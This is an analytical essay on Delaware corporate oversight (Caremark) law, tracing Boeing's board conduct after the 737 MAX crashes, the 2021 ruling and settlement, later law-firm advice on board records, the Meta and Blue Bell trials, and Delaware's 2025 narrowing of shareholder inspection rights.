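Lion Air Flight 610, a new 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Satellite data showed the airplane rising and falling as MCAS repeatedly forced its nose down. The FAA soon estimated that, without a software change, the existing fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing's own assessment was consistent with that estimate.

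The earliest message to the directors in the record is a half-page email that Dennis Muilenburg, McNerney's successor as chief executive, sent on November 5, a week after the crash. Muilenburg named the bodies investigating, passed on a statement by Indonesian investigators that the airspeed indicator had been damaged during the airplane's last four flights, and wrote, "We believe the 737 MAX fleet is safe." He did not mention MCAS or its reliance on one sensor.

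Abrams and Shindel defended the delay and the omissions. They wrote that the airplane had gone down at sea and Boeing depended on Indonesian authorities to recover it and share data, so many details were still emerging or unknown. They added that discovery might turn up earlier contacts with the board. Their explanation is reasonable for the first few days but less convincing for what the email left out. On November 6, one day after the email, Boeing warned airlines that a false sensor reading could push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. Someone at the company presumably knew this when Muilenburg wrote to the board.

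The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7 requiring new instructions for pilots. In response, Muilenburg emailed the chief financial officer with his concern that the flight manual might become a compliance matter and hold up deliveries.

The next exchange with the board followed a November 12 report in *The Wall Street Journal* that Boeing had withheld information about the new flight-control system from airlines and pilots. On November 13, Arthur Collins, a director, forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg and wrote that he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board. David Calhoun, the lead director, also advised Muilenburg to contact the directors. Muilenburg sent a memo that day calling the article "categorically false."

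These emails help the directors a little, because two directors wanted the board informed. But they had no independent source on airplane safety, so they asked the chief executive about an accusation against the company he ran, and he denied it. Nothing in this exchange suggests they asked to hear from the chief engineer or the Safety Review Board.

On November 23, the day after Thanksgiving, Muilenburg held a call with the board about the Lion Air crash. Attendance was optional, and there are no minutes. Abrams and Shindel described the call as "a special Board meeting" devoted solely to Lion Air. They said the briefings after the crash covered the judgment of Boeing's engineers and the FAA that the airplane was safe to fly.

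The directors' description of the call is awkward for them. If it was a board meeting, an officer should have taken minutes. If it was an informal call, the lack of minutes is unremarkable, but the board had still not formally met about the crash almost four weeks after it happened. The missing minutes are of limited use to the shareholders, though. At Blue Bell, the secretary had recorded small items but not listeria, which suggested that nobody had raised it. At Boeing, nobody took minutes of the call, so the shareholders cannot use their absence to show what the directors asked or how hard they pressed. Calhoun later told the press that the board had considered whether to recommend grounding the fleet after Lion Air. The shareholders answered that no minutes recorded such a discussion, but it could have taken place on this call.

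The agenda for the regular December board meeting is better evidence. It allotted five minutes to eight items, including Lion Air, and another five to a legal memo that covered the crash among other topics. The discussion may have run longer than planned, but the agenda is a fair guide to what the organizers thought was important seven weeks after the crash killed 189 people.

That same month, Diana Sands, the chief compliance officer, gave the Audit Committee a risk management update that did not list product safety among the company's compliance risks for 2018. According to the pension funds, the board also awarded Muilenburg more than $31 million for the year that month, including a cash award of $13 million tied partly to performance.

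In February 2019 the board considered conducting its own investigation of the 737 MAX, but decided to delay any investigation until regulators had finished theirs or until the board thought one appropriate. Unlike a gap in the minutes, this decision is evidence of a choice. The directors could say they had considered the question and deferred to the official investigators, who lead the inquiry after an air accident. Shareholders could reply that the directors knew an investigation was possible and put it off while airlines kept flying the airplane.

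### The second crash and the new committees

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later. The pension funds alleged that the FAA did so over Boeing's objection. Abrams and Shindel wrote that the directors learned on the evening of March 12 that MCAS might have been involved, met the next morning and recommended grounding the airplane. Both accounts could be true if managers resisted until the board stepped in. But the lawyers' source for the board's recommendation was the transcript of a later press interview with Calhoun, a defendant. His account may be accurate, but minutes of the March 13 meeting would have been much better evidence.

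Within days, Collins emailed Calhoun to propose that the board spend an entire meeting on quality. The records look different from April onward. The board scheduled more than two hours for the 737 MAX at one meeting, compared with ten minutes in December. This is strong evidence of a change, because both figures come from the same board's timetables and any gap between planned and actual time affects both.

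In April the board also created a temporary committee to examine how Boeing designed and built its airplanes. Its chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had been on the board since 2009. The committee held fact-finding sessions where directors could question people below the chief executive about the airplane. The earlier records show no sign that directors had done this before, but many did not attend. Creating the committee was still a real step, because for the first time some directors were specifically assigned to examine airplane safety.

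In August 2019 the board made the arrangement permanent by creating the Aerospace Safety Committee. Shareholders later sued over the board's oversight after that date, and the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). The pension funds treated the 2019 reforms as proof of what had been missing before. New committees alone don't prove that much, because a board may improve a system that already worked. But the old charters show that no committee was responsible for overseeing safety, and the board took only about five months after the second crash to make one responsible.

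## The 2021 ruling and the settlement

Boeing's directors moved to dismiss the pension funds' suit in March 2021 and filed 88 exhibits in support. Zurn heard argument in June and ruled on September 7 that the funds had shown demand futility for the main oversight claim against the directors.

### No system for hearing about safety

Zurn held that airplane safety was mission critical at Boeing, as food safety had been at Blue Bell in *Marchand*, and that outside regulation required the board to oversee it rigorously. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' and officers' liability, noted that she considered *Marchand* "dispositive" because the allegations were so similar. The directors therefore tried to show that Boeing's documents looked better than Blue Bell's.

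The directors pointed to the Audit Committee, which was responsible for "risk oversight." Zurn replied that the committee had concentrated on financial risks and, according to a summary by the Delaware law firm Potter Anderson, had never assessed the safety risks of the 737 MAX. The committee's charter was broad enough to cover safety, but the documents did not show that the committee had used it to oversee safety.

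To decide whether the board regularly discussed airplane safety, Zurn relied heavily on its conduct in the months after the Lion Air crash, beginning with the first call, which was optional. When directors discussed the crash, they focused on continued production, and they did not consider the airplane's safety until April 2019, after the FAA had grounded it. This is only indirect evidence of what the board did before the crash, but it is fairly persuasive, because a board with a settled routine for discussing safety would probably have used it after 189 people died.

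The lack of a reporting rule was harder to explain. The directors' lawyer conceded that he could point to no written protocol requiring managers to report to the board on airplane safety. The reports in the record didn't look like the product of a firm unwritten custom either, though witnesses at trial might have described one. Managers sent them ad hoc, with only favorable or strategic information, and Zurn called them "one-sided at best and false at worst." When managers mentioned safety in these reports, the directors did not press for more.

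Managers had also seen warnings about the 737 MAX that never reached the board. A similar failure had helped AmSouth's directors in *Stone v. Ritter*, but their board had a committee and regular reports on the subject. When a board has neither, warnings that stop at management count against the directors, because they are further evidence that the board set up no oversight system.

The directors also relied on the FAA's approval of the airplane and on safety programs that managers ran. Zurn answered them much as Strine had answered Blue Bell's directors. An airplane can satisfy its regulator, and managers can have their own safety process, even if the board has no way to learn of a problem.

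### The Lion Air crash as a red flag

The funds also brought a prong two claim, arguing that the Lion Air crash was itself a red flag and that the directors ignored it. Prong two assumes that the directors had a reporting system, but Zurn had just concluded that the funds adequately alleged that the board had none. She left open whether the law recognized their prong two theory in that situation and assumed, as the directors argued, that they did have a system. Even so, she wrote, the board "nonetheless ignored the Lion Air Crash" and what came out afterward about the 737 MAX.

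Under this reasoning, the better the directors made their reporting system sound, the harder it was to explain why they had not questioned the airplane's design after the crash.

The directors said that Muilenburg had briefed them repeatedly, and that both Boeing's engineers and the FAA had judged the airplane safe to fly. Relying on engineers and a regulator isn't obviously bad faith, especially during an official investigation. Zurn answered that the board "passively accepted Muilenburg's assurances." At the pleading stage, that was a fair inference from the emails and the December agenda, but a less secure one for the November 23 call, for which there were no minutes. If the directors had questioned Muilenburg closely on that call, the claim that they ignored the crash would have been much weaker.

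### More than a case about minutes

Most of the damaging evidence in *Boeing* came from documents other than the board's minutes, although people often summarize the case as one about what the minutes left out. Those omissions did matter, particularly on whether the board had considered grounding the airplane after the first crash. The directors' lawyers complained that the funds' only evidence on this point was the absence of any minutes.

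The first shareholders to use Section 220 received few records. Boeing gave one of them 81 documents and another 389, as Zurn recounted in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022). A laborers' union fund then took its inspection request to trial and obtained more than 41,000 documents, including executives' papers, internal emails and material that Boeing had withheld from other shareholders as privileged. The two lead pension funds received these too, along with later board minutes, which brought their total to about 44,100.

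Zurn drew on slide decks, emails, talking points and the directors' own exhibits as well as minutes, so she could compare what managers knew with what they told the board. With only the minutes, the funds could have argued that the board never discussed MCAS, but they would have struggled to show that anyone at Boeing had information worth discussing.

A gap in the record was not conclusive, even with so many documents produced. The directors' lawyers pointed out that when Glasscock inferred in *Chou* that missing evidence did not exist, he said only later discovery would show whether he was right.

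### The Collins email

The funds also had to show that directors knew they were falling short, a state of mind that lawyers call scienter. Zurn first inferred this knowledge from the missing committee, discussions and reporting rules, as the Delaware Supreme Court had done in *Marchand*. She added that she didn't need to infer it, because "the difficult scienter element is directly met by the Board's own words."

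Some of the important words came from an email that Arthur Collins sent to lead director David Calhoun on March 15, 2019, five days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash and two days after the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. Collins proposed spending a full two-day board meeting on "a review of quality within Boeing." Zurn thought the email helped show that directors understood they should already have had a way to get safety information.

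The directors' lawyers objected strongly in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, quoting contrary passages. Collins had written that the meeting would underscore the board's "unwavering commitment to quality and safety." He also wanted Boeing to announce the meeting carefully, to avoid suggesting that the company had a systemic quality problem, which he didn't believe it had.

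The email is weak evidence of what directors knew before the second crash. Collins was one director, writing after that crash about what the board should do next, and he might have reached his view that same week. But the proposal to spend a whole meeting on quality suggests that the board had not been giving the subject much time. His belief that there was no systemic problem doesn't help the directors much, because the board had no regular way of finding out whether there was one.

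More broadly, the lawyers objected that if courts treat such an email as evidence of bad faith, "no director will dare to raise possible improvements" after an accident. They cited another 2021 Delaware decision, *Pettry v. Smith*, in which the court treated a company's efforts to repair harm as a sign that its board had not acted in bad faith.

The worry is reasonable. Collins had also forwarded the news summary to Muilenburg in November and asked, in effect, for a briefing. He was among the few directors whose emails show any effort to get the board more information, and the funds' lawyers used his words against the whole board. Shareholders would have found no record from a director who had the same thought but telephoned Calhoun, or from one who never had the thought.

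The email, however, hurt the directors only because the board had done so little beforehand. If a safety committee had already been meeting every quarter and receiving engineers' reports, Collins's proposal would have looked like an extension of the board's work after a disaster. The claim would probably have survived even without the email, because Zurn had already inferred the directors' knowledge from the structural gaps.

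That reply is convincing as an account of the 2021 decision, but it is less reassuring to directors deciding whether to write such an email, because they can't be sure how a judge will later view their board's earlier efforts. The risk is much lower for a board with a solid record of safety reviews and greatest for boards with poor oversight, where a blunt message from a director would do the most good.

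### Calhoun's public statements

Zurn also relied on press interviews that Calhoun gave in 2019, before he became chief executive. The funds alleged that he falsely claimed the board had met within 24 hours of the Lion Air crash, considered the airplane's risks and whether to recommend grounding it, and met within 24 hours of the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Accepting these allegations, Zurn wrote that each of Calhoun's statements was "knowingly false."

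She used the statements as evidence of what Calhoun thought a board ought to do. By boasting of safety oversight that the board had allegedly never carried out, he showed that he at least "knew what the Company should have been doing all along." After telling reporters that the board had met and had considered grounding the fleet, he could not easily argue that he didn't realize it should have done so.

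The directors' lawyers attached interview transcripts to their *Motion for Clarification* and argued that the funds had misquoted Calhoun. When a reporter asked whether Muilenburg had briefed the board within 24 or 36 hours of the Lion Air crash, Calhoun answered that he couldn't give the hours, but that it was "very, very quickly." The lawyers wrote that, about the second crash, he had said the board met within a day of learning that MCAS might be involved, which was not the same as meeting within a day of the crash.

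The transcript supports Calhoun on the 24-hour figure for Lion Air, because the reporter suggested it and he didn't adopt it. But "very, very quickly" is a generous description, since the earliest message to the board in the record came a week after the crash. The dispute over grounding was harder to resolve from documents, because the best evidence would have been testimony from the directors on the November call.

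The Collins email raises a concern about candor that the interviews don't. If the ruling makes directors reluctant to tell one another that a problem needs attention, the company loses a possible safeguard. Shareholders and the public lose little if directors become more careful about describing their oversight to the press.

### What Zurn dismissed and what no court decided

Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, whom the funds accused of failing to monitor safety and covering up risks, but she did not clear the officers of wrongdoing. She dismissed the claims because the funds had not pleaded facts showing that the directors were beholden to the officers or dominated by them, so the board could still fairly decide whether Boeing should sue. The directors had a personal stake in a suit over their own oversight, but that did not prevent them from judging a separate claim against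 the officers.

The funds also challenged the board's decision to let Muilenburg retire with unvested stock awards, despite his alleged role in giving directors misleading information about safety. Zurn dismissed that claim too, because the funds had not shown that the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability for it.

The remaining claim still had to be proved. The directors' lawyers feared that readers would miss this, since Zurn had written sentences such as "The Board publicly lied about if and how it monitored the 737 MAX's safety." At the settlement hearing in February 2022, she said that her decision "did not conclude the directors were in fact liable" or had breached their duties.

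Even the funds' lead lawyer, Joel Friedlander, told Zurn at that hearing that the claim about the years before the Lion Air crash would have been very difficult to win at trial. He would have had to prove that directors acted in bad faith, and that a proper oversight system would have caught the defect before Boeing built and sold the airplanes. He thought the claim about the months between the crashes was stronger, but it would have supported much smaller damages, because fixing and grounding the fleet after the first crash would still have cost Boeing an enormous amount.

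Friedlander also said there was no case law on how to prove damages from an oversight failure. Boeing had redacted legal advice to Muilenburg and the board, and the funds did not know what managers had told directors orally or why the company had not started its own investigation. Testimony on those points could have helped either side.

Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling would reach. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, thought Caremark claims were becoming "easier and easier" to plead, as The D&O Diary reported. The blog predicted more suits but emphasized the unusual facts, especially two fatal crashes within five months. Bainbridge's worry now looks somewhat overstated, since Zurn herself dismissed the second Boeing suit on August 13, 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) describes that decision as protecting boards from second-guessing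 after bad events.

### The $237.5 million settlement

The two sides met with a mediator, a retired federal judge, on September 3, 2021, four days before the ruling, and held four more sessions after it. On October 6 they agreed in principle that Boeing would receive $237.5 million.

The directors' and officers' insurers paid the entire $237.5 million settlement. The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) quotes terms that required no contribution from the directors or Boeing. The directors denied all wrongdoing. The money went to Boeing, less the $18.26 million fee that the plaintiffs' lawyers requested, which Zurn considered more than reasonable. That would leave Boeing about $219 million.

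Zurn called the settlement the largest Caremark recovery in Delaware, but it was only about 1 percent of what the crashes had cost Boeing. In 2020 the company put those costs at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation. The $550 million of available insurance is a more realistic comparison. The settlement used about 43 percent of that coverage, and claims against Boeing itself could also have used up part of it.

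Boeing sent paper notices to more than 96,000 shareholders, and two objected. Both wanted the directors to contribute personally or express remorse. Clinton Krislov, the lawyer for one objector, said Muilenburg had left the company with $62 million and argued that even $1 million from him would have sent a signal. Friedlander answered that the insurers would not have funded a deal that also required personal payments. He considered Muilenburg the defendant most likely to owe damages after a trial, but doubted that Muilenburg had more than $237.5 million.

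Zurn sympathized with the wish for contrition but replied that "the directors have not been held liable." She also doubted that she could reject an otherwise reasonable settlement for lacking a confession. Her reasoning is sound for a judge protecting the company's interests, but it limits the case's force as a financial deterrent, because the directors paid nothing toward the largest Delaware recovery of its kind. The court did publicly accuse the board of lying in its opinion, which the directors' lawyers said had "real consequences" for them.

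The likely alternative to settling was a special litigation committee, the device that later ended the AmerisourceBergen suit. Friedlander told the court he had no doubt that Boeing's board would have formed one. He didn't expect the committee to clear everyone, but its investigation would have stopped the case for a long time and used insurance money to pay lawyers. The committee might also have settled for less and ignored the reforms the funds wanted.

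Boeing and the funds negotiated those reforms separately from the settlement payment. Several of the reforms closely match the oversight gaps described in the 2021 ruling, although Boeing had already created its Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019.

| Gap that Zurn described | What Boeing agreed to do |
|---|---|
| No committee responsible for airplane safety | Keep only independent directors on the Aerospace Safety Committee, and seek relevant expertise for its members |
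| No regular safety discussion by the board | Have the chief aerospace safety officer report to the full board at least twice a year |
| No protocol for reports from managers | Write into the committee's charter that it must receive reports on matters such as FAA airworthiness directives and employees' safety complaints |
| Warnings that stopped at management | Create an ombudsperson to whom employees doing delegated FAA work can confidentially take concerns |

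Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep at least three such directors on the board. It wrote the separation of chairman and chief executive into its bylaws, and promised to consider safety when setting executives' pay and to report its safety improvements publicly. The ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, so concerns raised with the ombudsperson still go through management before they reach directors.

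One objector thought these terms missed the main problem and asked for a certified pilot on the board. Zurn answered that prong one requires directors to arrange for reports, not to have the technical knowledge themselves. Friedlander argued, fairly, for some expertise because directors may receive a report without understanding its significance.

Zurn approved the settlement on February 23, 2022, and entered final judgment on March 22, according to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Boeing had to keep the ombudsperson program for five years and the other reforms for at least four. Counted from the final judgment, the minimum term for most of the reforms ended in March 2026.

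## How boards and their lawyers changed the record (2019–2026)

Boeing agreed to its reforms to end a lawsuit. Lawyers recommended similar changes to directors at other companies, most of whom had not been sued. *A New Caremark Era* (Shapira 2021), a law review article on the revival of oversight suits, reports that large law firms sent clients memos on compliance and record-keeping after each of the main rulings from *Marchand* onward. The firms advised directors to review their compliance programs regularly and to make sure the minutes showed it. There is much less evidence of what boards then did, and no published study appears to compare the content of board minutes before and after the rulings.

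### What the law firms advised

In December 2019, two months after *Clovis*, the lawyer Michael Peregrine suggested on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog that boards adopt a plan of action in response to *Clovis* and *Marchand*. Such advice became more specific after the Boeing ruling in 2021, because Zurn had described in detail what Boeing's board lacked.

About a week after that ruling, Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* gave boards a fairly complete set of instructions. The firm warned that a charter giving the audit committee responsibility for risk in general might not protect directors. It advised boards to name their company's critical risks in a committee's charter, schedule regular reports on them and check periodically for new ones. It also recommended a channel for bringing employees' complaints to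 the board, and warned that courts may give little credit to a channel that senior managers control.

Two lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges concentrated on how a plaintiff would read the files. Radin and Glasser (2021), in *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight of "Mission Critical" Product Safety*, warned that a court might draw several conclusions before trial:

- If similar companies have a board safety committee and this one has none, that may count against its directors.
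- If the word "safety" appears only in passing in agendas, minutes and presentations, the board discussed safety only in passing.
- If an agenda gives a subject five minutes, the board spent five minutes on it.

More generally, they wrote, shareholders will argue "that what isn't documented didn't happen", and will often succeed at the pleading stage. A board can counter each of these inferences, and the one about time is probably the easiest, since a secretary can note how long a discussion lasted.

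### Fuller minutes or leaner ones

In most of their published advice, law firms recommend that boards document their discussions more thoroughly. Shapira quotes a Duane Morris lawyer who wrote to clients after *Hughes*, a 2020 case involving a China-based company. The judge in that case had drawn inferences from missing documents, and the lawyer told clients that judges look at what the minutes contain "and more importantly, what was not" in them.

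The advice was much the same in 2026. Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026) recommends that boards maintain and document their oversight, including the work of active committees. Romanek's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case*, from the law firm Cooley, adds that good records can help win a motion to dismiss and may also convince shareholders' lawyers who inspect them that there is no case to bring.

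The clearest pressure in the other direction also comes from Holland & Knight, which reminded companies that shareholders could use a company's own records against it. The firm advised preparing internal documents on crisis management, investors and publicity "with the expectation that they will be disclosed to regulators or derivative plaintiffs." It did not recommend shorter minutes, and in the same memo it told boards that "the key is a record of board oversight." But an executive who took the warning seriously would probably write fewer frank emails during a crisis, when directors most need frank information.

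None of these five firms publicly advised boards to write less. The sample is small, and published memos may not reflect what lawyers say in private. A firm that thought its clients' minutes were too revealing would have little reason to say so where judges and plaintiffs' lawyers could read it.

Longer minutes are not necessarily more candid. The firms want evidence that directors received reports, asked questions and followed up, but they say little about recording disagreement. A secretary could list every safety presentation and still leave out an engineer's doubts or the fact that a director remained unconvinced. Lawyers would call these sanitized minutes, which omit or tone down doubts, dissent and bad news so that nobody can use the minutes against directors.

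The two kinds of Caremark claim give directors some reason to want minutes like that. A long list of presentations helps defeat a prong one claim because it shows that a reporting system existed. Leaving out a warning removes one piece of evidence for a prong two claim that directors knew of a problem and ignored it. But the omission is risky because the warning may survive in other records, as it did in *Clovis*, where it was on the board's own slides. And if directors did respond to the warning, minutes that leave it out won't show that response, which would be their best defense.

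### Whether boards changed

Shapira asked practicing lawyers whether the memos had any effect. Jane Goldstein, a partner at Ropes & Gray, told him in August 2020 that directors used to leave documentation "to the lawyers, but now the non-lawyers have gotten the message too." They often asked her how best to record discussions of compliance. Her account is plausible, but she is paid to give this advice, and she described directors' questions rather than what their boards later wrote down.

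Counts of court decisions are more precise but harder to interpret. *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw* (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2022) reports that Delaware judges refused to dismiss the suit in four of the first nine opinions on Caremark claims after *Marchand*, a high rate for a claim that had almost always failed. By November 2022, the trial courts had published 21 opinions on motions to dismiss such claims.

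At about that time, Securities Law Blog's *Caremark Is Alive And Well* reported "a dramatic uptick" in dismissals and attributed it to boards reading the opinions and adding written oversight systems. That is probably not the main explanation, because oversight suits usually concern events from years earlier. The 2021 Boeing opinion was about conduct between 2011 and 2019, and most boards sued around the time of the uptick would have acted before they could learn much from *Marchand*. It seems more likely that plaintiffs' early victories attracted weaker suits, which judges then dismissed.

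If Romanek is right that good records discourage lawyers from suing, the dismissal rate also leaves out the boards that improved most, because nobody sues them. The share of suits dismissed could rise because boards improved or because lawyers filed weaker suits, and it could fall because only the strongest claims still reach a judge.

Cornerstone Research's *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (2026) covers 164 derivative suits that settled between 2019 and the first half of 2026. All of them ran alongside a securities class action, in which investors sue over false or misleading statements that affected the price they paid for shares. Many were follow-on suits that reused the class action's allegations. The total therefore includes claims unrelated to oversight and omits oversight suits with no matching class action, so it is not a count of Caremark settlements.

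The evidence about Section 220 demands is somewhat better, and it suggests that many companies responded by fighting them. A board that keeps the fuller records its lawyers recommend may still resist letting shareholders inspect them. In a 2020 study cited by Shapira, James Cox, Kenneth Martin and Randall Thomas found that litigation over inspections had become longer and more complex. A Delaware judge drew on their work that November in a case about the drug company Gilead Sciences. She allowed the shareholders to seek their legal expenses, reasoning that companies commonly obstructed inspection demands that were supposed to be quick and cheap.

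The closest study on committees concerns the risk of lawsuits against directors in general. *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that some firms appeared to respond to this risk by changing who sat on their compensation committees. Others reduced pay and insider trading, both of which can provoke suits. The study appeared only five months after *Marchand*, so it can't show how boards reacted to that case, but it gives some reason to think that directors who fear a lawsuit will change a committee as well as its paperwork.

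### Shapira and the critics

Shapira attributes the revival of Caremark claims to shareholders getting better at finding facts. In his view, the legal standard remained high, but Delaware judges became more willing to order inspections of company records and to include emails and even LinkedIn messages. With those documents, shareholders could describe in detail what directors knew. He makes a similar argument about merger lawsuits in a companion article, *Corporate Law, Retooled*.

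Shapira acknowledges that the cases fit this theory only partly. In *Clovis* and *Chou*, judges relied mostly on formal board materials, which shareholders could have obtained years earlier. In *Marchand* and *Hughes*, the important evidence was what the companies did not produce. Wider access to emails therefore can't explain those four successes. He makes the more modest claim that investigating before suing improves a shareholder's chances, especially now that judges hold missing documents against directors. The Boeing case, decided after he wrote, supports his theory better because Zurn drew on executives' emails.

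He also accepts that directors almost never pay damages themselves. He expects the law to influence them through their lawyers' memos, the stress of a lawsuit and damage to their reputations. His main example is Blue Bell, which at first limited the harm to its public image and was the fifth-largest ice cream maker in the country in 2016. After Strine's opinion in 2019, reporters returned to the story and emphasized the board's neglect of food safety. This is fair evidence that a lawsuit can change news coverage, but it doesn't show whether Blue Bell lost customers or other boards behaved differently because of the coverage.

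Critics worry that such claims have no clear limit. UCLA professor Stephen Bainbridge, who thought the claims were becoming too easy to plead, wondered whether they might "swallow the whole of corporate law," as quoted in Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Red Flags and Caremark*. After a large loss, a plaintiff can nearly always name the risk that caused it, call that risk critical and find a meeting where the board spent little time on it. Ordinary bad judgment or bad luck may look like bad faith in hindsight.

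Delaware judges have shared some of this concern. In *Clem v. Skinner*, shareholders sued Walgreens directors because its pharmacies had dispensed insulin pens in full boxes of five even when a prescription called for fewer. The company had already settled a whistleblower's suit over the practice. The judge dismissed the case and, according to Hogan Lovells, warned that weak Caremark claims "do more harm than good" because they use up companies' resources and weaken the deference courts give to business decisions.

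Dismissals like that one are also the best answer to Bainbridge, because they show that the doctrine has not expanded very much so far. According to *2024 Caremark Developments*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, judges required bad faith under both prongs, usually found it only in extreme circumstances, and generally limited liability to failures to oversee the risk of breaking the law. In *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial* (2026), the court refused to extend Caremark to a failed investment and alleged wrongdoing at another company.

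These limits are not entirely secure. The Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit over AmerisourceBergen's opioid sales even though a federal judge had found after a trial that the company complied with the law. The grounds were fairly technical, but the directors had to keep defending themselves. Shapira would also set wider limits than most judges have. In *Mission Critical ESG*, he argues that courts should ask whether a risk is critical to the company's success, even if it is not a legal risk. If courts adopted that test, Bainbridge's worry would be much better founded, because nearly every business failure involves a risk that was critical to success.

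Some critics think director liability is redundant where a government agency already enforces the rules. Shapira replies that regulators have too few people to catch most wrongdoing, and can seldom charge top executives because knowledge is scattered across a large organization. Boeing supports his argument, since the FAA had approved the 737 MAX.

The box-ticking objection is harder to answer. Shapira concedes that a company might produce an excellent paper trail as "window dressing" without changing its behavior. He replies that documentation makes a subject harder to neglect and improves discussion. Even directors who only want to protect themselves in court end up putting compliance on the agenda and getting more information from managers. The records also help investigators later find out who knew what.

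His reply is fairly convincing for boards that start with no regular reports. If Blue Bell had required a quarterly report on food safety, a manager would have had to either mention the listeria results or deliberately leave them out. A board that already receives regular reports may gain much less from more documentation, and might just get more polished slides. Shapira wrote in 2021 that it was too early to measure the costs and benefits, and the later counts of suits and settlements don't measure them either.

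### The Meta and Blue Bell trials

For decades, Caremark claims were dismissed or settled before any director had to testify at trial. On July 16, 2025, such a claim against a public company's director went to trial in Delaware "for perhaps the first time," Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Meta's shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders of failing to protect users' privacy, which had led to a $5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission. They sought $8 billion.

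The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm secretly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. It followed the pattern Shapira describes. In 2019 a Delaware judge ordered Facebook to give shareholders emails about data privacy, including Zuckerberg's. The plaintiffs later argued that the directors had let him and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, run an illegal business in users' data. The defendants denied this, saying that Facebook had strong privacy protections and that Cambridge Analytica had deceived it.

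The trial was scheduled for eight days. Jeffrey Zients, a former director, testified on the first, and the parties announced a settlement on the second, before Zuckerberg took the stand. Carliss Chatman, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025), thought the prospect of answering detailed questions in public might have made the stakes feel more real. DLA Piper (2025) also suspected that fear of testifying had helped produce the deal. Both were guessing at the motive, since the terms were still secret at the time.

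That November, Reuters reporter Tom Hals wrote that Meta would receive $190 million, all of it from directors' and officers' insurance. The board also agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers. A Delaware court had approved the deal by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

The payment was a little over 2 percent of what the shareholders had sought. They had also accused Zuckerberg of insider trading and the board of overpaying the government to protect him from personal liability, so the payment is an imprecise measure of what an oversight claim is worth. As at Boeing, insurers paid and no court found a director liable. Columbia law professor Eric Talley told Bloomberg Law that directors and their lawyers "still don't really know" how much exposure they face. He thought the judge could easily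 have ruled for Zuckerberg because the claim was so hard to prove.

The older Blue Bell case went to trial in February 2026, nearly seven years after Strine revived it, and became the first Caremark trial to be completed. Marchand's estate had taken over the case by then. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025) reports that Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook ruled in December 2025 that the company's $60 million settlement in 2020 had resolved a related suit but not Marchand's own. Insurance may help explain why the case went through a full trial. Many companies' insurers have paid to settle such claims, but Blue Bell's leaders went to trial without that coverage, according to the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026).

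Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, testified that Blue Bell's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports from the plants. Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) paraphrases him as describing staff and production meetings, as well as monthly board meetings "that produced detailed minutes." The staff and production meetings could help the directors if they show that food safety news reached the board in ways the minutes didn't record. The detailed minutes help them less, because the more detailed the minutes are, the harder it is to explain why they don't mention listeria.

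The Blue Bell trial ended in late March. The directors' testimony had "raised the court's eyebrows" about how the company reported and monitored red flags, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026). The article still rated a win for the directors as highly probable because the shareholders had to prove bad faith.

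## Delaware narrows what shareholders may inspect (2025–2026)

The suits against the directors of Blue Bell, Boeing and Meta all drew on company records that shareholders had obtained under Section 220. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature passed SB 21, which narrowed the right to those records. Shareholders can still get a board's formal papers fairly easily. Emails, text messages and executives' files, which supplied some of the most damaging evidence against Boeing's board, are now much harder to get.

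### Palantir and the emails

Before the amendment, shareholders normally received formal board materials and had to show a need for anything else. The leading case on when that need extended to emails came from a dispute between Palantir, then a privately held technology company, and an early investor.

KT4 Partners, run by Marc Abramowitz, began investing in Palantir around 2003 and built a stake worth an estimated $60 million. Abramowitz later fell out with Alex Karp, the chief executive. In August 2016 KT4 asked Palantir for information it was entitled to under a contract among the investors, and Palantir promised to respond soon. On September 1 Palantir instead amended the contract, raising the minimum holding for this right from five million shares to ten million. KT4 had about 5.7 million. Palantir sued KT4 the same day.

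KT4 then made a Section 220 demand. The Court of Chancery allowed KT4 to investigate the amendments but refused to give it emails about them. In *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies Inc*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) reversed that refusal. Palantir had repeatedly failed to hold annual shareholder meetings, had used email in connection with the amendments, and conceded on appeal that it had no minutes or resolutions about them. Strine wrote that a company that documents its decisions formally can probably satisfy shareholders with those documents alone, but that a company that conducts formal business by email "cannot use its own choice of medium to keep shareholders in the dark".

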